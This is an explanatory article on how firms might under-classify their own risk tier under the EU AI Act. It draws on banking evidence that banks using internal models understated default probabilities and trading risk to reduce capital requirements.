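# Gaming of Self-Assessed Risk Tiers under Tiered AI Regulation

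## Risk tiers that firms assign to themselves

Under tiered regulation, a firm's duties grow with the risk of what it sells or does. The regulator defines a few levels of risk and attaches light duties, or none, to the lowest and heavy duties or a ban to the highest. The European Union's AI Act works this way, as do, in a different form, the rules that set how much of its owners' money a bank must put at stake. Risk usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which is the definition in *Risk levels*, a guide by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

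Regulated firms often assign their own products or models to a legal risk category, called a self-assessed risk tier, and their duties depend on that category. Under the AI Act, the firm that does this is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

A company that sells software for handling CVs decides for itself, before the first sale, whether its product is high-risk under the AI Act, and needs nobody's approval. The Act's high-risk uses include analysing and filtering job applications, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. If the product does this, the company must manage its risks, document it in detail, control the quality of its data and build in human oversight before selling it. If the product only files incoming CVs by vacancy, an exception for minor tasks may take it out of the high-risk tier and remove most of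 these obligations. A tool that materially influences hiring may be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

### Bank capital and banks' own models

Banks have worked under a version of this arrangement for much longer. A bank lends mostly borrowed money, chiefly its customers' deposits. The rest is its capital, which is essentially the owners' money (assets minus liabilities), though regulators sometimes also count other funding, such as certain long-term debt. Capital absorbs losses first. According to Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, governments require a minimum because taxpayers may have to pay to rescue a failing bank and because its failure can damage the wider economy. The bank's owners bear neither cost, so without a minimum they would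 tend to hold too little capital.

Since 1988 the Basel Committee, where national bank supervisors agree on common standards, has scaled minimum capital to risk, so that a bank needs less capital against a safe government bond than against a loan of the same size to a struggling restaurant chain. The bank multiplies the size of each exposure, such as a loan or bond, by a percentage called a risk weight. The sum of the results is its risk-weighted assets. The capital requirement is the minimum share of that sum that the bank must fund with its owners' money.

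Euromoney's *Risk-Weighted Assets* describes two ways to set the weights. Under the standardised approach, the regulator fixes them. Larger and more complex banks may instead use their own statistical model, called an internal model, whose estimates go into a formula that the regulator supplies.

Suppose the capital requirement is 8% and a bank lends €100 million to a manufacturer. With a standardised risk weight of 100%, the bank needs €8 million of capital. If its internal model gives a weight of 50%, it needs €4 million. The borrower is just as likely to default, but the bank can use the other €4 million to support more lending.

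### Why the first assessment goes to the firm

According to Weber, regulators handed over this task mainly because they could no longer keep up. During the 1990s, banking became more complex and more dependent on computer models, and the gap widened between what banks knew about their own risks and what their supervisors could find out. Regulators tried to make use of the banks' knowledge by allowing banks' models into the rules. The Basel Committee did so in 1996 for market risk (losses from changing prices) and then, in the revision known as Basel II, for credit risk (the danger that borrowers do not repay).

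The argument that firms know their own products best is even stronger for AI, because a system's tier depends on its intended purpose, which the provider decides. The intended purpose is the use that the provider states for the system in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) accordingly make the provider responsible for the assessment, under the supervision of national authorities.

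Another reason firms assign their own tiers is that regulators have limited staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, calls on the Commission to give its AI Office adequate people and money, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. It also attributes part of the trouble firms have had in complying to delays in setting up national authorities. An authority in that position could not examine every AI product before sale, and trying would be a poor use of its time because the great majority are low-risk products such as spam filters and video games. Low-risk products should carry light duties, and a compulsory official check to confirm that each one is low-risk would itself be a heavy duty.

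But the firm that makes the assessment also bears the burden that follows from it. Weber describes the capital requirement as a kind of tax on risk, so a bank that uses an internal model helps to assess its own tax. The CV company is in the same position, except that its burden is compliance work rather than capital. The firm's knowledge makes it the natural assessor, but also makes its assessment hard for anyone else to correct. Weber argues that the use of internal models left regulators open to capture by the banks, meaning that they were liable to see matters as the banks did.

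A provider with a stake in its own classification will not necessarily get it wrong. A provider that under-classifies, placing its system in a lower tier than the law requires, risks fines and the loss of customers. A large employer buying a CV tool, for example, might well prefer a seller who accepts the high-risk label and can show the paperwork. There is far more evidence from banking than from AI on how strongly such pressures deter under-classification.

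### The AI Act's tiers and dates

The European Commission describes the AI Act as sorting AI systems into four levels. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026. The second level covers high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product regulated under the laws in Annex I or a safety component of one, or if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. The duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. The third level carries only transparency duties, such as ensuring that people know they are talking to a machine. All other systems are minimal-risk, and the Act adds no rules for them. General-purpose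 models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have had separate rules since August 2025, with an upper tier for models that pose systemic risk.

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties from their original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Lawmakers justified the delay partly by the lack of technical standards that would show firms how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Because of the delay, no provider yet owes the high-risk duties, so claims about how firms will classify their systems once those duties apply are still predictions.

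### Four things that "gaming" can mean

People who worry about self-assessment often talk about firms "gaming" the tiers. The word covers at least four kinds of conduct, which differ in how blameworthy they are and in what would stop them.

A firm can lawfully move its product to a lower tier by redesigning it or redescribing it. For example, scoring the creditworthiness of natural persons is a listed high-risk use, but the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude a tool that scores the owner of a small unincorporated business using only business data. A vendor that removes personal data from its product to qualify has done what the rules encourage, which is hard to object to. Redescription is more awkward because intended purpose comes from the provider's own documents, so new wording can in principle lower a system's tier while the software stays the same. The Commission has tried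 to close this gap. Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them, and authorities are to judge the combination when a firm splits one system into several harmless-looking modules. However, the guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

**Optimistic judgment.** Some of the Act's terms are vague, and a firm can resolve each doubt in its own favour without saying anything it believes to be false. For example, it is unclear whether a CV tool "materially influences" a hiring decision if it highlights the passages that match the job advertisement and leaves the reading to the recruiter. The Commission's draft would keep a tool that scores or ranks applications in the high-risk tier and could exempt one that only supplies general background information. Highlighting falls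 somewhere between the two, and a maker who hopes for the lighter tier will probably see it as closer to supplying background information. A bank faces the same temptation when it chooses which past years are a fair guide to how often its borrowers will default.

**Knowing misreporting** occurs when a firm knows the correct answer and reports another. For example, a maker's own tests show that its tool ranks applicants, but the maker writes an assessment that describes a filing system. The result can look identical to optimistic judgment, because the difference lies in what the firm knew, which outsiders can seldom see. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a review of the banking research, conclude that large banks often exploited their discretion in modelling to reduce their capital requirements. This establishes a motive and a result, but not how much of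 the conduct was deceit. For AI, the best evidence of what a firm knew is likely to be the written assessment that a provider must prepare when it exempts its own system, and must hand over if an authority asks.

Firms can also persuade lawmakers to loosen the rule itself. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation. The European Union presents this as a clarification, arguing that the old wording risked covering systems that the risk-based approach never justified including, and it may be right. Even so, some systems may leave the high-risk tier without any provider changing its assessment. Rules can also tighten, and the same regulation added the ninth ban. Evidence from banking suggests that the pressure to loosen rules can be strong. Behn and his co-authors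 find that national regulators weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own banks.

A firm that reports a lower tier is under-classifying its product if it knowingly misreports, or if it makes an optimistic judgment that a court or authority would have decided the other way. The lower tier is correct if the firm has genuinely redesigned the product or if the rule has changed to require that tier. But loosening a rule can lower the average reported tier without changing the actual risk, so a statistic on reported tiers would capture the effect of the looser rule along with cheating.

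### Error and drift

Firms will also make honest classification errors, but these should go in both directions, with some firms too cautious and others too relaxed. Downward drift, by contrast, is a fall over time in the average tier or risk estimate that firms report, without a matching fall in actual risk.

Gaming is hard to distinguish from honest error by counting the systems declared high-risk. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are high-risk under a correct reading of the law, and providers make unbiased errors in one case out of ten. They then place ten high-risk systems in the lower tier and 90 low-risk ones in the upper, so they declare 180 systems high-risk. Unbiased error inflates the upper tier in this way where most products are low-risk. A reported total of exactly 100 would therefore not prove accuracy. Providers could also reach that total by wrongly exempting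 30 of the 100 high-risk systems and wrongly including 30 of the 900 others, an error rate nine times as high in the direction that saves them money.

Even when firms act in good faith, their self-assessments can skew toward lower risk tiers. A firm whose first assessment comes out high-risk has a strong incentive to get a second opinion, while a firm whose first assessment comes out low-risk has little reason to look again. Firms are therefore more likely to correct mistakes that cost them money than mistakes that save them money.

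The scatter is well documented in banking. The European Banking Authority found that differences in balance sheets and regulation could not explain half of the variation in banks' risk-weighted assets, according to GlobalCapital's *Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says EBA*. The headline attributes that half to the models, but the finding leaves them only as a possible cause. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, also describes "unwarranted variability" in the results of internal models. This variation is troubling, but honest disagreement between modellers could explain it about as well as gaming could. Detecting drift requires tracking a measure of risk that the banks did not produce themselves, such as the number of borrowers who later defaulted, over time.

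The question is whether the banking record predicts downward drift in the tiers that AI developers report, and which of the bank regulators' remedies would carry over. Those remedies are benchmarking portfolios, in which every firm assesses the same set of cases; output floors, which stop the result of a firm's own model from falling below a set fraction of the standardised result; and supervisory challenge, in which an authority examines a firm's assessment and can demand changes. Banks and AI developers have much the same incentive, but they work in different settings. A bank reports a number and revises it as its loans are repaid or go bad, whereas an AI provider picks a category, often just once, and may never learn that it picked wrongly. A bank in the euro area also needs the ECB's approval before it can use an internal model, and the ECB goes on monitoring the model afterwards, while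 the maker of the CV tool starts selling on the basis of its own assessment.

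## How a bank's own risk estimate sets its capital requirement

For loans, the main estimate from a bank's internal model is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. The bank bases this estimate on its own records and judgment. The Basel Committee's public formula, which is the same for every bank, then converts the PD into a risk weight.

### From a rating to a risk weight

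When a manufacturer asks for a loan, the bank looks at its accounts, debts and industry, and places it in one of several grades from very safe to nearly insolvent. Every borrower in a grade gets the same probability of default (PD), the share of such borrowers that the bank expects to default in an average year. If 10 of every 1,000 borrowers in the grade have defaulted in an average year, the PD is 1%.

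Three more figures describe the loan. Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of the debt that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted, after selling any collateral. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at the time of default. Maturity (M) is the number of years left on the loan. The Basel Committee explains in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) that all banks using the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach estimate their own PDs. Banks on the "advanced" version also estimate LGD and EAD. On the simpler "foundation" version, the regulator supplies the LGD.

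For a loan to a large company, the formula gives the capital requirement K as a fraction of the exposure:

K = LGD × (N(x) − PD) × A

x = (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)

A = (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b), with b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and variance one, so N(x) is the probability that a random draw is x or lower. G is the inverse of N, so a fraction PD of draws fall below G(PD). The symbol ln is the natural logarithm.

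The formula is based on the idea that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. Asset values depend partly on the company's own circumstances and partly on the state of the economy, which affects all borrowers. R, the asset correlation, measures how strongly the economy affects asset values. G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse, and N(x) is the expected default rate among the grade's borrowers in such a year.

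Multiplying N(x) by LGD gives the loss in the terrible year. The formula then subtracts PD × LGD, the loss in an average year, because banks are supposed to use interest income and provisions (money set aside for bad loans) to cover ordinary losses. The remainder, K, is what the Committee calls the unexpected loss. The factor A, which adjusts for maturity, equals 1 for a one-year loan and rises with M because a longer loan gives the borrower's finances more time to deteriorate.

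The Basel Committee, not the bank, sets R. The Committee derived it from supervisors' data on company defaults, and it almost exactly equals 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD). R runs from 24% for the safest companies down to 12% for the riskiest, whose defaults depend more on their own troubles than on the economy. Companies with annual sales below €50 million get a reduction of up to four percentage points. *CRE31 IRB approach*, the Committee's current rule text, raises R by a quarter for loans to large financial institutions.

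Risk-weighted assets are 12.5 × K × EAD. The 12.5 is the reciprocal of the 8% minimum, so 8% of the result is K × EAD. Converting to risk-weighted assets allows the bank to add the loan to others that have standardised weights.

### A loan of €100 million

Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a large company for 2.5 years and expects to lose 45% if the company defaults. The table shows the formula's calculation for a PD of 1% and a PD of 0.5%.

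| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year, N(x) | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year at 45% LGD | €6.31 million | €4.40 million |
| Less the loss in an average year | €0.45 million | €0.23 million |
| Maturity factor A | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

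The weights agree with the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which lists 92.32% and 69.61% for these inputs. Halving its estimated probability of default cuts the bank's requirement by about a quarter and frees €1.8 million of capital, enough to support another €33 million of lending at the lower weight.

The proportional saving is larger for safer borrowers. In the same table, halving a PD of 2% lowers the risk weight by about a fifth, from 114.86% to 92.32%, while halving a PD of 0.10% lowers it by a third, from 29.65% to 19.65%. The second change is a difference of five defaults a year among 10,000 borrowers, and few banks have enough records to tell which estimate is right. The current Basel rules limit the problem at the lowest PDs by setting a minimum of 0.05%, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee.

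Capital is proportional to loss given default (LGD). A newer table in the Basel Committee's *CRE99 Application guidance* assumes an LGD of 40% instead of 45%, and its weights for the two PDs are 82.06% and 61.88%, eight-ninths of the older ones. A bank on the advanced approach can therefore reduce the capital required for a loan by about 11% by arguing that it would recover 60% of the loan rather than 55%.

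The Committee chose the severe one-in-a-thousand standard partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates. The standard protects well against scattered errors, which largely cancel out across thousands of loans, but less well when the estimates are all too low. Suppose a bank's loans all run for one year and have a true PD of 1%, but the bank reports 0.5% for each. Under the formula's own assumptions, losses would exhaust its minimum capital and provisions about once in 250 years instead of once in 1,000.

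### Where the bank has discretion

A bank can arrive at the lower PD without falsifying any data. Suppose 0.5% of the borrowers in a grade defaulted in each of eight calm years and 3% in each of two recession years. The ten-year average is 1%. If the bank uses only the latest five years, all calm, it gets 0.5%. The Basel rules call for a long-run average and at least five years of data, which limits this choice but does not eliminate it. The bank may also adjust the historical figure, for example because it has since tightened its lending standards.

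The definition of default also gives banks some discretion. Under the Basel rules, a borrower is in default if it is 90 days late with a payment or if the bank considers it unlikely to pay in full. A bank that is slow to judge borrowers unlikely to pay records fewer defaults and so reports lower PDs. On the foundation approach this lowers the requirement, because the LGD stays the same. On the advanced approach the effect is less clear, because the defaults the bank does record are the worse ones, which should raise its own LGD estimate.

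Banks also design their rating grades. Suppose half the borrowers in a grade have a PD of 0.5% and the other half 1.5%. As a single grade with a PD of 1%, they get a risk weight of 92.32%. If the bank splits them into two grades, the average risk weight falls to 87.60%, about 5% lower for the same loans. Finer grades are usually more accurate, so a supervisor would have trouble objecting. A bank may also run several rating systems side by side. *Minimum requirements for IRB Approach*, part of a 2006 EU directive, required such a bank to document why it assigned a borrower to one system rather than another.

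A bank also chooses which portfolios to move to internal models, and when. A loan with a 45% LGD and 2.5 years to run reaches a 100% risk weight at a PD of about 1.3%. If the standardised weight is also 100%, the bank saves capital by using a model for borrowers with lower PDs and leaving the rest on the standardised approach. Under the rules, a bank should extend its models to the rest of its business over time, but it proposes the timetable and can start where the savings are largest.

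Finally, a bank can ask its supervisor for permission to change a model it already uses. It has more reason to ask when the model has begun to produce high PDs than when it produces low ones. Supervisors can refuse, but banks decide which requests to make.

### Trading risk and the count of bad days

Regulators can check the models that banks use for trading much more precisely. Each day, a bank reports its value at risk at the 99% confidence level that regulators require. A one-day value at risk of €10 million means the bank expects to lose more than €10 million on one trading day in a hundred.

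The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) explains how a bank's own risk estimate determines its capital requirement. The bank calculates value at risk for a ten-day period and averages it over the previous 60 business days. The requirement is three times that average, or the previous day's figure if that is higher. The multiplier of three allows for risks that models tend to miss, such as extreme price movements and sudden changes in how markets move together. Banks complained that the multiplier was too high and might discourage them from using models.

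The multiplier rises if the model performs badly. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), a bank compares its one-day value at risk with its trading results over about 250 days and counts the days on which the loss was larger. An accurate model should produce two or three of these exceptions. The multiplier stays at three for up to four exceptions. For five to nine, it rises in steps from 3.4 to 3.85, unless the bank can show that the model is sound. At ten or more, it goes to four almost automatically. A bank with an average ten-day value at risk of €30 million would therefore need €90 million of capital with up to four exceptions and €120 million with ten or more.

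The Committee acknowledged the test's limits. An accurate model will produce five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years by chance, and a model that covers 97% of days instead of 99% will produce four or fewer in 12.8% of years. Still, if trading results follow a normal distribution, the 97% model understates value at risk by only about a fifth, so one year of data is usually enough to reveal a fairly modest understatement.

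The Basel Committee has since replaced value at risk in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Its *MAR33 Internal models approach* still gives banks flexibility in designing the model. Backtesting still uses value at risk, and the Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach* keeps the thresholds of five and ten exceptions, with a multiplier that now runs from 1.5 to 2. A day on which the bank cannot produce the figures counts as an exception, so missing data does not help the bank. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must return to the standardised approach.

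### Why the check is weaker for loans

A bank can check a trading model's daily forecast against market prices the next day, but a probability of default (PD) is a one-year forecast of an event that seldom happens. In *Credit Risk Modelling* (1999), the Basel Committee concluded that a test like the one for trading would need "an impractical number of years of data", covering several credit cycles. Most loans also have no market price that would show a deterioration before the borrower defaults.

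Lending to more companies does not solve this, because defaults bunch together in recessions. If a very large group of borrowers has a true PD of 1%, the Basel formula's asset correlation of 19.3% implies a default rate below 0.5% in about half of all years, with a few very bad years raising the average to 1%. A bank that claimed a PD of 0.5% for this group would seem right, or even cautious, about half the time. Real correlations may be lower than the formula's, which would make default records somewhat more informative, but a supervisor would probably still have to wait for a recession to learn much.

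The theoretical paper *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) shows that a regulator can induce honest reporting by penalising banks whose losses are unlikely under their own models. But this fails when an optimistic model differs from an accurate one mainly in its prediction of extreme losses, because the regulator finds out only when those losses occur. A bank with little capital is then already in default and cannot pay a penalty. Basel II has an automatic multiplier for trading but not for loans. For loans, banks must compare their estimated default probabilities with the defaults that follow, and supervisors decide how to interpret the difference.

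### Why regulators adopted internal models

Regulators had reason to accept these weaknesses because the fixed weights of 1988 also worked badly. Weber notes that a loan to IBM carried the full 100% weight as a corporate loan. Banks soon learned to rearrange their business around the weights. In an example Weber takes from the economist Robert Merton, a bank cut its capital charge to an eighth by receiving the return on a pool of mortgages through a swap (a contract to exchange payments) instead of owning the mortgages. The bank exploited a crude rule written by others, without misreporting anything.

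Capital requirements for trading were the first to use banks' own risk estimates. The Committee proposed a standardised method in April 1993, but banks asked to use the models they already ran for their own purposes. The Committee agreed in a 1995 proposal and adopted the change in January 1996, with the multiplier and the backtest as safeguards.

The change took longer for loans. In its 1999 report, the Basel Committee hoped that credit models would bring capital closer to actual risk and give banks less reason for the kind of rearrangement that Merton described. But it saw significant problems, mainly with data and validation, and doubted that it could solve them in time for the planned revision of the rules. It consulted on a narrower arrangement in *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) and adopted it in June 2004 as part of Basel II. Banks would supply the inputs, and the Committee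 would supply the formula and the correlations. This kept banks' full portfolio models out of the capital rules but did not solve the validation problem. The Committee's *Update on work of the Accord Implementation Group* (January 2005) called validating the systems behind the estimates one of the greatest challenges of Basel II.

In the Basel II text, the Basel Committee reserved the right to scale the results up or down to keep overall minimum capital broadly steady while still giving banks an incentive to adopt the more advanced approaches. Regulators therefore intended part of any fall in a bank's requirement after it moved to internal models, and such a fall does not by itself show that the bank underestimated its risks.

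## Evidence that banks underestimated risk to hold less capital

A bank's capital requirement can fall after it adopts an internal model even if the bank estimates risk honestly. Its loans may be safe, and the Basel Committee intended the switch to lower requirements slightly. Economists have therefore looked for cases where a bank's risk estimates determine its capital requirement for some loans but not others, to see whether the estimates change when capital depends on them.

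Germany created such a situation when it adopted Basel II in 2007. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied it in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022. They used the German central bank's credit register, which records each bank's lending of €1.5 million or more to a borrower. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data applied to use internal models, because the systems were expensive. Those 45 banks had average assets of €133 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for the rest, and made about half of the loans.

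The 45 banks had to move their loans to internal models gradually. Each gave its supervisor a plan for moving them portfolio by portfolio over at most five years, and the supervisor had to approve the model for each portfolio first. Supervisors took applications roughly in order of arrival and held back models based on too little data. For several years, the same bank had some company loans under its internal model and others still under the standardised approach. It reported probabilities of default (PDs) for both groups, but only the PDs in the first group affected its capital at that point. The bank also had some reason to report accurate PDs for the second group, since the supervisor was still judging the model.

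### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

The table gives the average PD that the 45 banks reported and the share of loans that went into default within the following year.

| Year | Internal model: average PD | Internal model: actual defaults | Standardised: average PD | Standardised: actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
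| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

For loans whose capital requirement depended on the bank's estimated probability of default (PD), the actual default rate exceeded the estimate every year, by between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points. For the other loans, the estimate was almost exact in 2008 and too high afterwards. Some overprediction is normal in a recovery, because models are fitted to past data, and German default rates fell from early 2009.

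In a 2016 draft of *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig estimated that banks' predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low, a figure that the published abstract omits. The final data are consistent with this estimate, since over the five years together the banks predicted that 1.76% of the loans would default and 2.59% did. In a 2014 draft, Behn and colleagues also wrote that the reform "adversely affected the credit risk of financial institutions". The final version makes the narrower claim that loans under internal models were at least as risky as the others and needed much less capital.

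The internal-model loans in the table may have gone to a different kind of company, so the researchers looked at companies that borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks in the same year, with one loan under an internal model and another under the standardised approach. The banks should have assigned nearly the same PD, because a PD describes the borrower, not the loan. Under German loan contracts, a default on one loan usually counts as a default on all of the borrower's loans.

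Banks' estimates of a company's probability of default (PD) were 22% to 29% lower when those estimates affected their capital requirements. If a bank whose capital was unaffected put a company's PD at 0.50%, a bank whose capital was affected typically put it between 0.36% and 0.39%. The 22% figure is more cautious because it also accounts for any general optimism by a bank in a given year. For the median borrower, with a reported PD of 0.38%, correcting the gap would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

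### Where the gap was widest

Behn and colleagues also sorted the internal-model loans into four equal groups by reported PD. In the group with the lowest PDs, the banks predicted that 0.06% of loans would default in a year, and 0.53% did. In the group with the highest PDs, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction. The incentive to underreport PDs is also strongest for the safest borrowers, because the capital requirement under the Basel formula rises fastest when PDs are low. Replacing the reported PDs with actual default rates would raise the capital requirement on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%, with €24.4 billion of that from the group with the lowest PDs.

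The 76% figure needs some caution. When estimates contain random errors, many of the lowest ones are too low by mistake, so a group chosen for its low PDs will tend to default more often than predicted even if every bank is honest. But random errors should also make the PDs in the top group too high, and those were too low as well, so random error alone does not explain the result. The sample years also include a deep recession, which raises defaults above the average-year rate that a PD is supposed to describe. Comparing two banks' estimates for the same company avoids both problems and is the better guide to the size of the underestimate.

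Underestimation also varied with capital. It was large among banks whose capital was at most 9.9% of risk-weighted assets, while borrowers from banks above 16.7% defaulted less often than predicted. For the same company in the same year, the bank with less capital reported the lower probability of default.

The banks do not seem to have lowered their risk estimates for existing borrowers. When an existing loan moved from the standardised approach to the internal model, its PD did not change significantly. The gap came from new lending. Among loans that ended up under internal models, the PDs of those made in the 12 months after the reform underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than the PDs of those made in the 12 months before. Standardised loans showed no such difference. The researchers suspect that supervisors would have noticed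 a sudden drop in PDs for old loans, whereas a loan officer can leave a doubt about a new client's management out of the file without changing the approved model. They did not observe any officer doing this.

### What the banks charged their borrowers

Banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on internal-model loans and 7.9% on the others. For the same company in the same year, the rate on the internal-model loan was one to two percentage points higher. The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from each loan's repayment schedule and the interest payments in the borrower's accounts. A bank that believed its own low PDs should have charged less, if anything, so somebody at these banks probably knew that the loans were riskier than the reported PDs implied.

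This evidence is only suggestive. The same-company comparison uses 1,677 observations of inferred interest rates, compared with more than 50,000 for probabilities of default. A lender may also charge more because the borrower has few alternatives. Supervisors could not have run this test because they did not see the rates.

The large banks gained most from the reform. Those that adopted internal models increased lending by about 9% relative to those that did not, with the largest increase for companies with low PDs, where the capital saving was greatest. Within the group of 45, though, the larger banks understated PDs somewhat less than the smaller ones. Behn and colleagues suggest this may be because the largest banks had other ways to cut their capital requirements, such as through their estimates of loss given default (LGD) or trading risk.

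### Several banks' estimates for the same loan

In the United States, banks often fund large corporate loans together, as a syndicate. For syndicated loans of $20 million or more, the authorities collect the probability of default (PD) that each of the biggest banks assigns. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these reports from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, covering 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers. They measured how far each bank's PD was from the median PD for the same loan in the same quarter.

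Some banks consistently reported lower PDs than others. One bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median and another's 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. For each percentage point by which a bank's Tier 1 ratio (its highest-quality capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) was lower, its PDs were about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the median PD of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the gap in PDs between low-capital and high-capital banks reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third.

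Reverse causation would produce the opposite pattern, because a bank that reports low PDs shrinks its risk-weighted assets and so raises its Tier 1 ratio. Plosser and Santos also find the pattern when they compare each bank only with itself over time. A bank's PDs fall relative to its peers' when its capital falls, so permanent differences between banks can't explain the result.

Other details fit a motive to save capital. The link with capital was stronger for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio, and weaker for companies listed on a stock exchange, about which the public already knows a good deal. It was also stronger for riskier borrowers, but this is weaker evidence because Plosser and Santos measured the gap in percentage points. A bank that cut every PD by 10% would show a bigger gap on a PD of 5% than on one of 0.5%. The PDs of low-capital banks also explained less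 of the interest rates they charged, as if the banks had priced the loans on information that they left out of the reported PDs.

The American study cannot establish which banks' estimates were right, because it compares them with other banks' estimates rather than with actual defaults. If all 15 banks were too optimistic, the median would be too. On average, only 2.4 banks reported a probability of default for each loan. Some banks were still running their models in parallel with the old rules, so their estimates did not yet affect their capital. The German study does compare estimates with defaults, and the American one shows that the link between low risk estimates and thin capital is not limited to Germany. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version of the American study, reports the same main results.

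### Trading losses beyond the reported limit

Trading risk allows a cleaner test of whether banks underestimate risk, because the outcome is known the next day. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions (losses beyond the reported value at risk) per quarter. This rate should hold however much risk the bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher value at risk.

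Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected exception figures for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter over the whole period, close to the expected number, but they averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. They overstated their trading risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis.

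A crisis surprises all banks, so the researchers compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity (its owners' money as a share of total assets) fell by one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread), it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. That increase is more than twice the average number of exceptions. The link was stronger for banks with larger trading operations, after a poor quarter for the bank's shares, and when the whole financial system was under stress.

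Some banks may have lost capital and had bad models at the same time simply because they were worse prepared for 2008. Begley and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing banks on either side of a threshold in the backtesting rules. At the fifth exception in a year, a bank's capital multiplier starts to rise and supervisors examine its model more closely. A bank with four exceptions therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Banks with five exceptions may have slightly worse models than banks with four, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

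The trading data also show how a bank can lower its risk figure without breaking any rule. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova used the model descriptions that 17 large banks published between 2002 and 2019 to examine three settings that the rules leave to the bank.

A bank can estimate its losses by replaying past market movements (historical simulation) or by generating many random scenarios (Monte Carlo simulation). Banks that used Monte Carlo simulation reported about 10% higher risk. The capital rules require a ten-day figure, which a bank can estimate directly or get by multiplying its one-day figure by the square root of ten. Figures obtained by multiplying were 13% higher, although according to textbooks this method understates risk when markets are turbulent. Banks must use at least one year of past data, and those that used more than a year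 reported about 50% higher risk.

Banks with little equity were 30% less likely to choose the conservative settings. Outside turbulent periods, the looser settings did not lead to frequent exceptions, so banks that chose them were seldom penalised under the backtest. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), the most recent version of the study, also finds that banks using the softer simulation method had more market risk but reported less. These effect sizes come from comparing only 17 banks, and each setting can reasonably be defended on technical grounds. A bank's small treasury team, for example, might prefer historical simulation simply because it is easier to run and explain.

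The evidence from model changes is less damning. Sizova found that banks were slightly more likely to report switching to models that implied more capital than to models that implied less, although the former then performed worse. Banks may therefore cherry-pick more through settings they never revisit than through the model changes they announce.

*A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting*, a study of supervisory data, found that banks with more risk in their trading business reported lower risk weights on their loans, especially when capital requirements were binding. A supervisor who examined only the loan models would miss this connection.

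### Innocent explanations and the tests of them

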